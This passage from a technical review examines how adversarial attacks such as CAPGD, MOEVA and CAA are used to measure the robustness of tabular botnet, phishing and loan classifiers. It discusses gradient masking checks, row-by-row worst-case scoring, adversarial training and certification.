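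This test checks the gradient at only one point. A gradient that is usable at the start can vanish two steps later, and a large gradient can lead the attack to a point where it stops making progress. A zero gradient also doesn't prove that a better attack would succeed, as the results for the ballot networks at small budgets show.

**Loss along the path.** At every step, the evaluator records the model's loss, the constraint penalty, the distance, and whether the record is misclassified and valid. A constant loss suggests a flat surface. If the loss and the penalty rise and fall together, the attack may be cycling between invalid records, as in the example with one port's bytes and the total. A loss still rising at the last step means the attack stopped too early.

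For incomplete optimisation, Pintor and colleagues treat the attack as minimising its loss. They keep the best value so far, L̂, and calculate

$$D = \frac{b_{n-k} - b_n}{b_0 - b_n}$$

where n is the number of steps and k is 10. If the loss improves by 2.0 over 100 steps and by 0.01 over the last ten, D is 0.5%, and the attack has more or less converged. With only ten steps, D is 100% if the loss improved at all, as it was for the ensemble defence. CAPGD also took ten steps on CTU, so this check would need a longer run or a smaller k.

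A flat loss causes the opposite error. For defensive distillation, D was zero, as it would be for an attack that had converged perfectly. The check for unstable predictions was also zero, so only the checks for zero gradients and for unconstrained failure detected the failure.

Recording every step also reveals successes that the attack does not report. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the input from the last step even if an earlier step had produced an adversarial example. Simonetto and colleagues built CPGD on Torchattacks in 2023 and note that CPGD can discard a better intermediate record. CAPGD can also replace a valid adversarial example with an invalid record, so an evaluator should check every intermediate record against the model and the constraints.

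### Changing one part of the attack

One test is to repeat the attack with a margin loss computed from the logits instead of cross-entropy, keeping everything else the same. A large drop in robust accuracy suggests that the first attack failed because of saturation. Against defensive distillation, the adaptive attack APGD left accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR, a logit-based loss.

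But a logit loss can also do worse than cross-entropy. On the "Weakness into a Strength" detector, APGD reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with DLR. On deep neural rejection, it reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy and 20% with DLR. DLR did worse there because the logits became nearly equal far from the training data, which made its denominator extremely small. The evaluator should run both losses and count a row as robust only if both attacks fail on it. If neither loss works, the logit itself may be flat, or the constraints may be blocking the attack.

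**Many restarts.** If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of random starting points grows, the loss surface is probably bumpy. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points, which may be far too few. If each start succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n starts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each start succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attack with ten starts succeeds about 1% of the time, one with 1,000 starts succeeds 63% of the time, and one with 10,000 starts almost always succeeds. Attacking the digit network with logit squeezing took thousands of starts.

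On a heavily constrained table, most random starting points are invalid, so the attack may use up its steps getting back to valid records. Starting from valid records, such as candidates from a search attack, makes the test fairer. Restarts don't help when every start lies in the same flat region.

To test whether the constraints are blocking the attack, the evaluator removes them from both the attack and the scoring, then counts misclassified outputs and valid outputs separately. If nearly every output is misclassified but invalid, the gradient works and the constraints are the obstacle. If no output is misclassified, the problem lies in the gradient, the loss or the distance budget. A misclassified invalid record doesn't prove that a valid misclassified record exists, so this test can't rule out that the model is robust on valid records.

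The 2023 runs in which Simonetto and colleagues withheld the constraints from the attack resemble this test, except that the researchers still seem to have rejected invalid outputs. The phishing results show that this can be misleading. CPGD reduced RLN's accuracy to 21.7% when given the constraints, but only to 90.4% without them. Without the constraints, accuracy even rose with the attack budget, from 74.2% at ε = 0.25 to 90.4% at ε = 0.5, probably because larger changes broke more rules. The unchanged CTU accuracy in these runs is ambiguous for the same reason.

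One test gives the attack an **unlimited perturbation budget**. On images, if a model keeps any robust accuracy with no distance limit, the attack has failed, as it did on the ballot networks. In a table where some columns are immutable and connection counts can only rise, there may be no permitted way to turn a botnet row into one that the model calls legitimate, so the evaluator should remove these constraints for this test as well. Any distance limit used must also be large enough to have no effect. If CTU's 756 features each run from 0 to 1, two rows can be up to √756, or about 27.5, apart, so even the largest published budget of ε = 5 isn't unlimited.

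This test can show that an attack has trouble optimising, but not that the trouble matters at the original budget. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published defences with better reputations. APGD with an unlimited perturbation budget failed on all ten inputs for one defence and on two to five of ten for the others. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable, which is too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original input and still work well close to it.

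### Checks that don't follow the model's gradient

An attack with full access to the model can use gradients or ignore them, so a well-designed one should never do worse than a gradient-free search. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a search that beats a gradient attack as strong evidence of gradient masking. RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, later added a warning for such cases. Applied to the 2024 tabular results of Simonetto and colleagues, this rule would flag eight of the 20 models, because the search attack MOEVA reduced their accuracy more than the gradient attack CAPGD did. But MOEVA also handles constraints differently, so a flag on tabular data shows that the gradient attack missed adversarial examples, not that the gradients were the cause.

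One test compares the attack with random changes to each row within the same budget. If this noise fools the model on rows where the attack failed, the attack is faulty. If the attack does much better than the noise, its gradient carries useful information. Nassiri and colleagues used the gap between the two this way in 2026.

When the gradient attack and random noise both fail, we learn little, because random changes are a poor way to lower a score. In d dimensions, a random change of length ε typically moves a record only about ε/√d along any one direction. For CTU, with 432 changeable features and ε = 0.5, that is about 0.024. Noise that ignores the constraints will almost always produce invalid rows, so the noise should change linked features together and only increase connection counts.

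Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about 100 inputs with a few hundred thousand random samples each, starting far from the input and moving closer after every success. If none of 300,000 samples from a fixed distribution evades the model, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 100,000 samples from that distribution would. An attacker could still succeed by finding one of those rare samples.

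**Transfer from a smoother model.** If altered records computed on a smooth substitute model fool the target more often than a direct gradient attack does, the target's gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible and creating examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Nassiri and colleagues added two controls, checking that the substitute and the target agreed on unaltered rows and that the target gave the same answer when run twice on an unaltered row.

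Two models can agree on unaltered rows and still respond differently to changes, so a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. In the JPEG test, 78% of the examples fooled the substitute but not the target. The evidence is even weaker when the attack rarely fools the substitute, because most of the records passed to the target are then unchanged. This weakens the evidence from the failed transfers on CTU in 2023. Of the three architectures involved, only VIME was likely to supply many altered rows, because direct attacks had little effect on RLN and none on TabTransformer.

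In a **small exhaustive search**, the evaluator picks a few features, lists every permitted combination of their values and queries the model on all of them. The search can't get stuck, and if it finds no evasion, none exists among the listed records. But the list grows quickly. With ten values per feature, covering every pair of CTU's 432 changeable features takes about 9.3 million queries per row, and covering every set of three takes about 13 billion.

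The evaluator can make the list of candidates much shorter by using the links between features. The changeable features cover roughly 17 ports. An evaluator could add 1 to 12 connections on one port, as TCP or UDP, with one of ten packet sizes, and update the linked features each time. That makes 17 × 12 × 2 × 10, or 4,080, candidates per row, fewer than half of MOEVA's 10,000 queries. The evaluator would discard candidates that exceed the distance budget or violate the constraints. Even if none of the remaining candidates fooled the model, the search would not have tested changes to several ports at once or packet sizes between the ten choices.

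### When a larger budget appears to make a model safer

Some failures are visible in published figures without a new experiment. True robust accuracy can never rise with ε, but in the 2024 budget tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the measured figure under the combined attack CAA rose in several cases:

| Dataset and model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
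| LCLD, TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| LCLD, VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

For STG on the loan data, the measured figure at ε = 1 is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at both budgets:

$$\mathrm{RA}^{*}(5) \le \mathrm{RA}^{*}(1) \le \mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{CAA}}(1) = 38.5\%$$

At least 10.4 of the 48.9 points measured for STG at ε = 5 are therefore due to failures of the attack. By the same argument, so are at least 4.9 of the 7.1 points for TabTransformer. Random variation doesn't explain the rises, since the standard deviations between runs are below one point. The remaining 38.5 points for STG could be real robustness or further failures.

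Step size is one possible cause of the rise in robust accuracy at larger budgets. CAPGD's first step is 2ε, so at ε = 5 it starts with steps of length 10 and has only ten iterations to shorten them. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can avoid reporting such a rise by keeping the adversarial examples found at smaller budgets and counting them at larger ones.

The same check works for search budgets. In the 2023 tests on the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues raised MOEVA's budget from 10,000 queries per row to 40,000. Robust accuracy rose from 0.6% to 7.6% for RLN and from 26.9% to 33.2% for VIME. Perhaps the genetic search found valid adversarial examples and later dropped them from its population. Saving every successful candidate would prevent that loss.

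A model can also pass the check when an attack fails completely. On CTU, for example, accuracy under CAPGD stays constant as ε increases, so the model passes because accuracy never rises.

### Weighing the causes on CTU

Search attacks proved that TabNet, VIME and RLN have valid adversarial examples within ε = 0.5, so for these three models the gradient attacks definitely failed. The published evidence on each possible cause is uneven:

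| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints between features | PGD fooled an older network on every row, but only with invalid records; FENCE succeeded by changing linked features together | No direct evidence, but neither result covers the later models | Best supported, unconfirmed |
| Gradients that round to zero | Undefended ballot classifiers had them | PGD had usable gradients on the older network | Undecided |
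| Tiny gradients | One published formula uses unscaled steps | Rescaled steps also failed on VIME and RLN | Unlikely alone for those two, open for TabNet |
| Too few steps | TabNet's direct test had only ten | 100 steps also failed on VIME and RLN | Unlikely alone for those two, open for TabNet |
| Bumpy loss surface | CAPGD used only two starting points | None | Undecided |
| Flat parts of the network | TabNet's attention weights can be exactly zero | CAPGD works on TabNet for three other tables | Undecided |
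| Discrete features | Rounding can cancel small changes | CAPGD copes with the counts in the phishing data | Unlikely alone |

The 100-step results come from the 2023 study, in which Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD without MOEVA, so any success would have been visible. They also raised the distance to ε = 1, which had no effect either. They did not test TabNet that year.

Adversarial training can also help show whether gradients are zero. Simonetto and colleagues retrained the CTU networks on examples from PGD, without enforcing the constraints. When MOEVA then attacked with 40,000 queries per row, RLN's accuracy was 96.8% with retraining and 1.0% without it; VIME's was 90.7% and 1.3%. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues found that adversarial training cut TabNet's detection of unaltered botnet rows from 96.1% to 0.2%. If PGD had left every training row unchanged, retraining should have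 produced much the same networks. PGD therefore probably altered many rows, but this is weak evidence that the finished models have usable gradients, because gradients are usually larger early in training and a random start changes rows even when the gradient is zero.

Rounding and constraints may also hinder an attack more together than either does alone. In the 2023 version, Simonetto and colleagues round whole-number features back towards their original values. Suppose a port starts with 2 packets and 3,000 bytes, and the attack moves it to 2.9 packets and 4,350 bytes. The new values satisfy the cap of 1,500 bytes per packet. Rounding then returns the packet count to 2, which allows only 3,000 bytes, so the record becomes invalid. This would affect only records near the cap, and only if the software treats packets as whole numbers, so it can't explain every failure.

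The constraints are the leading explanation because they account for both PGD's failure and FENCE's success. MOEVA's results fit too, since it did far worse against VIME when it wasn't given the constraints. But the PGD and FENCE results come from ordinary fully connected networks at larger distances. For TabNet, no one has published the number of misclassified invalid outputs, which would show whether the gradient attack crossed the decision boundary.

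MOEVA's adversarial examples for TabNet allow a more direct test. An evaluator could draw a straight line from each of the roughly 391 original rows to its adversarial version and measure the logit and the constraint penalty at 100 points along it. A logit that stays flat and then drops suddenly would point to TabNet's attention masks or another step-shaped component. A steady fall with little or no penalty would show that CAPGD missed a usable valid route. The test would take about 39,000 queries, fewer than MOEVA makes for four rows.

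For TabTransformer and STG, the evidence doesn't show whether the attacks missed valid adversarial examples or had few or none to find. At ε = 0.5, even with 1,000 generations, MOEVA succeeds on less than one row on average against TabTransformer and on none against STG. Successful attacks on TabTransformer at ε = 5 show that it has valid adversarial examples further away, but not how many lie within the smaller budget. No attack has yet succeeded against STG on this dataset. The exhaustive search over single ports would be a sensible next test for TabTransformer, and also for STG if its open gates include any feature that an attacker can change.

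## What one attack's number can and cannot support

CAPGD fooled none of the five botnet detectors tested on CTU, so each model's robust accuracy under CAPGD was the same as its clean detection rate, and only about 11 rows separated first place from last. Anyone who chose a detector by that score would pick RLN, at 97.8%, with TabNet second at 96.1%. But when Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA, which adds the search attack MOEVA, for 1,000 generations, RLN and TabNet fell to zero, while TabTransformer and STG, which had tied for third, stayed above 95%.

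A gradient attack can also produce the wrong robustness ranking when it partly works. On the phishing data, Djilani and colleagues found that TabICL, a tabular foundation model, kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD. That was the highest accuracy among the seven models CAPGD could attack, and 35 points above TabPFNv2, the other foundation model. Adding MOEVA lowered accuracy to about 20% for TabICL and about 25% for TabPFNv2.

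Ignoring a dataset's constraints can also change how models rank. In TabularBench, when CAA ran on the phishing dataset without its constraints, RLN kept 90.1% accuracy and TabTransformer 82.5%, the two highest figures among the five architectures. When CAA respected the constraints, the same two models had the lowest accuracy, with RLN at 10.8% and TabTransformer at 8.9%.

All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a model with a higher figure is not necessarily more robust. To prove that one model is more robust than another, an evaluator needs a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second. Low figures are more informative than high ones because they leave a smaller range for the true value. A better attack could not lower TabNet's 0% at ε = 0.5, but RLN's true robust accuracy could be anything up to 97.8%.

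### Scoring each row by its worst attack

An evaluator with several attacks can count a row as robust only if all of them fail on it. For a set of attacks 𝒜,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : c(A(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for every } A \in \mathcal{A}\,\}$$

This is still an upper bound, but it is at least as tight as the result of the best single attack, which is in turn at least as tight as the average:

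$$\mathrm{RA}^{*} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}_{\mathcal{A}} \;\le\; \min_{A}\,\mathrm{RA}_A \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_{A}\,\mathrm{RA}_A$$

For VIME on the phishing data, robust accuracy is nearly the same under CAPGD (56.3%) and MOEVA (56.5%), but the two attacks succeed on partly different rows. Using both lowers robust accuracy to 49.5%. About 7% of all rows are vulnerable only to CAPGD, and another 7% only to MOEVA.

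Averaging is much worse when some attacks fail completely. TabNet's five results on CTU were 96.1% (three times), 13.0% and 0.0%. They average 60.3%, even though an attacker can evade TabNet on every row. Adding more failed attacks would raise the average further. The worst-case score in AURORA avoids this problem but still doesn't count rows on which only a weaker attack succeeds.

An attacker who can query the model, or a good copy of it, doesn't need to know in advance which attack will work on which record, because they can try them all and keep whatever succeeds. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the evaluator should state that limit in the threat model and simulate it. An average over whichever attacks the evaluator happened to install doesn't describe any particular attacker.

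Averaging over repeated runs causes a similar problem. VIME's 40.8% on CTU is a mean over runs with different random seeds. Counting a row as broken if any run succeeds would leave that figure unchanged if the same rows survived every time, but would lower it to about 1% after five runs if survival were independent between runs. The evaluator already has the results of each run and only has to combine them row by row.

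### AutoAttack and CAA

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced for image classifiers in 2020, is the standard example of worst-case scoring. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the logit-based DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified image, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradient. Because the settings are fixed, evaluators don't have to tune each attack, and bad tuning can easily make a defence look strong.

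CAA applies the same idea to tabular data by combining two attacks, CAPGD and MOEVA, and both are necessary. Simonetto and colleagues would have counted 477 breakable cases as robust without CAPGD, and 953 without MOEVA. The older gradient attacks, CPGD and LowProFool, added nothing, because CAPGD also succeeded in all 132 of CPGD's cases and all 3 of LowProFool's, and in 6,597 others. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thorough an evaluation is, and on CTU the failure of three gradient attacks is hardly stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of one.

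Even the combined attack, CAA, misses some adversarial examples. The graph search BF\* alone reduced STG's accuracy on the loan data to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA. Simonetto and colleagues left BF\* out of CAA because it is slow and added only five cases.

### Fixed attacks and adapted ones

Any fixed set of attacks also becomes a less reliable test once a benchmark adopts it, because developers tend to keep the defences that happen to stop it, and settings that suit one model may be too weak for the next. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), argues for adapting the attack to each defence. They broke thirteen published image defences, most of which had already been evaluated with some attempt at an adapted attack, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that this kind of evaluation can't be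 automated.

Adapting the attack to a tabular model could mean using logits where the probability saturates, or changing all the features of one network port together, as FENCE does. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues list the lack of adaptive attacks as a limitation and invite others to contribute them.

Adapted attacks take expert time, which makes them impractical for comparing hundreds of models. A sensible compromise is to run the fixed set on every model and adapt an attack only to those that someone intends to deploy or call robust. The evaluator can then add the adapted attack's successes to the row-by-row count, so the upper bound can only tighten.

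### Two hundred models, one attack

TabularBench is the largest application of a fixed attack to tables. It covers five datasets and the same five architectures, with standard or adversarial training. Each model trains on real records, either alone or with synthetic records from one of six methods. Five of these methods use generative models that learn the distribution of the table, and the sixth, Cutmix, mixes half the features of two rows from the same class. This allows up to 70 models per dataset and more than 200 in all. TabularBench runs CAA on every model at the attack's standard settings.

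Its main finding is that ordinary test performance doesn't predict robustness. On CTU, the five undefended models have AUCs between 0.979 and 0.996, but their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to 95.3%. Among all models with standard training, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy ranges from 0.03 to 0.22 across datasets.

After adversarial training, the correlation rises to between 0.70 and 1. The value of 1 is for CTU, where several adversarially trained TabNet models detect almost no botnet rows, so their accuracy is near zero both before and after the attack. A few such models can produce a near-perfect correlation, so this value is weak evidence about usable models.

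Synthetic records sometimes raised robust accuracy sharply, even without adversarial training. On CTU, TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 0% to 95.1% with records generated by WGAN and to 95.3% with records generated by TableGAN. These models may be robust, or the attack's 100 generations may be too few to break them, as they were for RLN. The benchmark's tests with larger budgets covered only adversarially trained models, so they don't show which explanation is right.

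Twelve CTU models from three architectures, including the TabNet with TableGAN records, have identical published precision and recall. The values match a model that flags 388 botnet rows and 7 legitimate ones. All twelve keep between 94.9% and 95.3% accuracy under CAA. They may all rely on the same strong signal, perhaps in a column that the attacker can't change, which would make their robustness real. At least one of them also responds to something the attacker can change, because the undefended TabTransformer misclassifies more rows when attacked at ε = 5. Checking whether the twelve flag the same rows, and which columns drive their decisions, would not require an attack.

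### Does adversarial training help?

Claims about a defence rely on comparing two upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can inflate either one. In the CTU results at 100 generations, adversarially trained RLN has 97.1% robust accuracy, about three points more than undefended RLN at 94.0%. The undefended figure falls to zero at 1,000 generations, so 94.0% is not a meaningful baseline, and the 97.1% might also fall with more generations.

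The 2023 tests by Simonetto and colleagues used four times the standard number of queries. Their results suggest that the defence does help and that the short search had understated its benefit. On the 2021 loan network, a short search would have overstated the benefit. An evaluator can't tell which error applies without running the search for longer on both the defended and undefended models.

TabularBench includes such tests for its hardened models, with up to 1,000 generations on CTU and three of the other datasets. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the best models trained on both adversarial and synthetic records remain robust. A longer search is practical, at least on CTU. MOEVA took 98 seconds against RLN at 100 generations, so 1,000 generations should take roughly 16 minutes.

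Robust accuracy also leaves out false alarms, and a detector that flags more of everything is harder to evade. The next table shows the phishing models before and after adversarial training. The false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate addresses that a model flags, follows from the published accuracy and recall:

| Model | Robust accuracy under CAA (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 |
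| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 6 → 9 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 7 → 8 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 |

TabNet has the highest robust accuracy in the table, but it flags more than half of all legitimate addresses. The gains for TabTransformer and RLN are much more convincing because their false alarm rates rise by only two or three points.

A model that flags every row has a robust accuracy of 100%, and no attack can lower it. Seventeen models in the benchmark's detailed results score exactly 100%, and all of them flag every row or nearly every row, so their robustness is real but useless.

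Adversarial training can also lower a model's clean and robust accuracy. On the loan data, STG's clean accuracy on the attacked class fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and its robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1%. These results, from a table by Simonetto and colleagues, contradict their statement that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases.

### Training on impossible records

Adversarial training usually relies on plain PGD because it is fast, even though it may produce impossible records. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such training protects against realistic attacks. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a malware record, while AIMED, which edits the actual program and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works, took 45 seconds.

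For botnets, they trained the type of network that FENCE had targeted on three parts of the CTU-13 recordings. One of these, Neris, appears to be the source of the CTU table, which TabularBench's software lists as "ctu_13_neris". None of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints, and all of the FENCE examples did. For malware, they used a random forest and computed the PGD examples on a substitute neural network. They also tested a text classifier, with misspelled words as the unrealistic examples and synonyms as the realistic ones. The table gives robust accuracy under the realistic attack, in percent:

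| Task and realistic attack | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, Neris (FENCE) | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot (FENCE) | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut (FENCE) | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware (AIMED) | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |
| Film reviews (TextFooler) | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |

Training on impossible botnet records worked as well as training on possible ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two attacks, PGD and FENCE. On Neris, the two attacks moved records in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means exactly the same direction) and changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

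However, the three scores of 100% have the weakness of any single-attack result. FENCE also follows gradients, so training on PGD examples could have made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. A search attack on the same networks would test this. The closest available evidence is from 2023, when RLN and VIME kept over 90% accuracy under MOEVA after PGD training. That result makes real protection more likely, but it came from different architectures and a different distance budget.

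On malware, the examples that took little compute to generate barely helped, and using 6,000 of them instead of 1,500 made no difference. Examples from MoEvA2 didn't help either, even though they all satisfied the written constraints. With them, the forest's accuracy under AIMED was 75.75%, slightly below the undefended figure. AIMED edits files without controlling how the features change, so its changes to the features were far larger and in a different direction.

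TabularBench found that its malware networks withstand CAA, but robustness to small changes in a feature table doesn't imply robustness to someone who can rewrite the program. AIMED evaded the undefended forest on about 24% of detected programs from the same dataset. The two results don't conflict, since both the models and the size of the changes differ.

### When impossible records count as successes

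Counting invalid examples as successful attacks causes the opposite error. Silva and colleagues note that some published evaluations do this. The size of the error depends on the data. In *CaFA*'s test on bank customers, robust accuracy under PGD is 0% if invalid records count as successes and 95.1% if they don't.

The 0% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, so it isn't a cautious estimate. A bank relying on it could reject a sound model, or trust a defence that only stops customers who could not exist. The 95.1% is a valid upper bound but a loose one, since the version of TabPGD that changes fewer features lowers it to 84%.

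AURORA takes a middle course and gives less weight to implausible successes. It measures how far the distance exceeds a threshold T, which is 2 for each categorical feature plus the absolute medians of the numerical ones. With x as the excess, the weight is

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & 0 < x \le T \\ T \,/\, (20x - 10T) & x > T \end{cases}$$

If the threshold T is 4, a success at distance 4 has a weight of 1, one at distance 6 has a weight of 0.55, and one at distance 12 has a weight of 0.03. But as Silva and colleagues describe it, AURORA penalizes invalid categories only beyond the threshold, so an invalid record close to the original keeps its full weight. Its validity test also checks only one-hot categories, not relations between columns. Rejecting invalid records is simpler and preserves the upper bound.

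Rejecting examples that violate constraints still requires a tolerance. If the repayment formula for a loan gives an instalment of 332.14, a value of 332.15 is probably a rounding difference, while 340 is an error. TabularBench's constraint checker lets the user set the tolerance, and a loose one lets an attack violate many constraints slightly and gain a little from each.

Robust accuracy also depends on the denominator. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that it equals one minus the attack's success rate only if every attacked input was correctly classified before the attack. Suppose 950 of 1,000 records are attacked and 650 are still classified correctly afterward. The figure is 68.4% of the attacked records but 65% of all records. Dropping invalid outputs from the total, instead of counting them as failed attacks, would also distort the figure.

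### What certification adds

Attacks can only lower the upper bound, and raising the lower bound above zero requires proofs, called certificates. One common method tracks the range of values that each part of the model can take. On the toy detector with z = 4a + 2b − 3, an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 can lower a from 0.60 to 0.55 and b from 0.50 to 0.45. The lowest possible score is then 0.1, which is above zero, so the detection is certified.

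In a network with several layers, these ranges become too wide. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The true score is always 0.1, but a method that treats the units as independent gets a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so it can't certify the record. Neither a failed certificate nor a failed attack therefore proves whether a model is robust.

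Tabular data is easier to certify in one respect, because the method can hold immutable columns fixed. The method can also ignore relations between columns, as proofs for tree ensembles can, but the proof must then cover invalid records too, which makes it harder and sometimes impossible. For every row that the older CTU network detected, PGD found an invalid record that fooled the network, so no method that ignores the constraints could certify any of those rows at the same distance. A solver that includes the constraints might, and most of CTU's relations are linear, which suits such solvers.

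For tree ensembles of moderate size, exact programs that find the nearest adversarial example give both upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. Certification methods for neural networks on tabular data are less developed, and attention layers like those in TabNet and TabTransformer are harder to bound than weighted sums. Neither of the 2024 CTU studies includes certificates, so the lower bound is zero for all five models. Based on the published evidence, STG's true robust accuracy on CTU could be anywhere from 0% to 95.3%.

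STG might also be the easiest to certify, because a solver has to consider only the changeable features whose gates are open. If no changeable feature has an open gate, STG's robust accuracy is exactly 95.3% at any distance.

### What to report

A robustness report should contain enough detail for a reader to see which attacker the figure describes and how hard the evaluator tried. For undefended RLN on CTU, the 2024 publications supply most of the entries:

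| Item | RLN on CTU |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows the model and the constraints, starts from detected botnet rows and can change 432 of 756 features |
| Constraints | 360 relations, as well as ranges and types; tolerance not specified |
| Distance | Euclidean, ε = 0.5; scaling of the columns not specified |
| Clean performance | Detects 97.8% of botnet rows; 81.9% of flagged rows are botnets |
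| Each attack alone | LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD 97.8%; BF\* 97.5%; MOEVA 94.0% |
| CAPGD and MOEVA combined, row by row | 94.0% |
| Search budget | 95.8% at 50 generations, 94.0% at 100, 24.1% at 200, 0.0% at 1,000 |
| Validity rate | Not published |
| Lower bound | Zero, without certificates |

The validity rate should consist of the shares of outputs that fool the model, that satisfy the constraints, and that do both, as in the 2021 results for CTU.

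Evaluators should increase the search budget until the result stops changing, but a plateau can be temporary. RLN lost less than two points between 50 and 100 generations, then 70 points between 100 and 200. The count of evaded rows changes only when a candidate crosses the threshold, so evaluators should also record the lowest predicted probability of the true class among valid candidates for each surviving row. If that probability is still falling, the search isn't finished, and if it has never changed, the search may have had no signal to follow.

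A limited search budget can be realistic if the attacker has to query a live system. In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues mention query limits and detection mechanisms as practical obstacles. The figure then needs to be reported with its budget, for example as 94% for RLN at about 10,000 queries per row.
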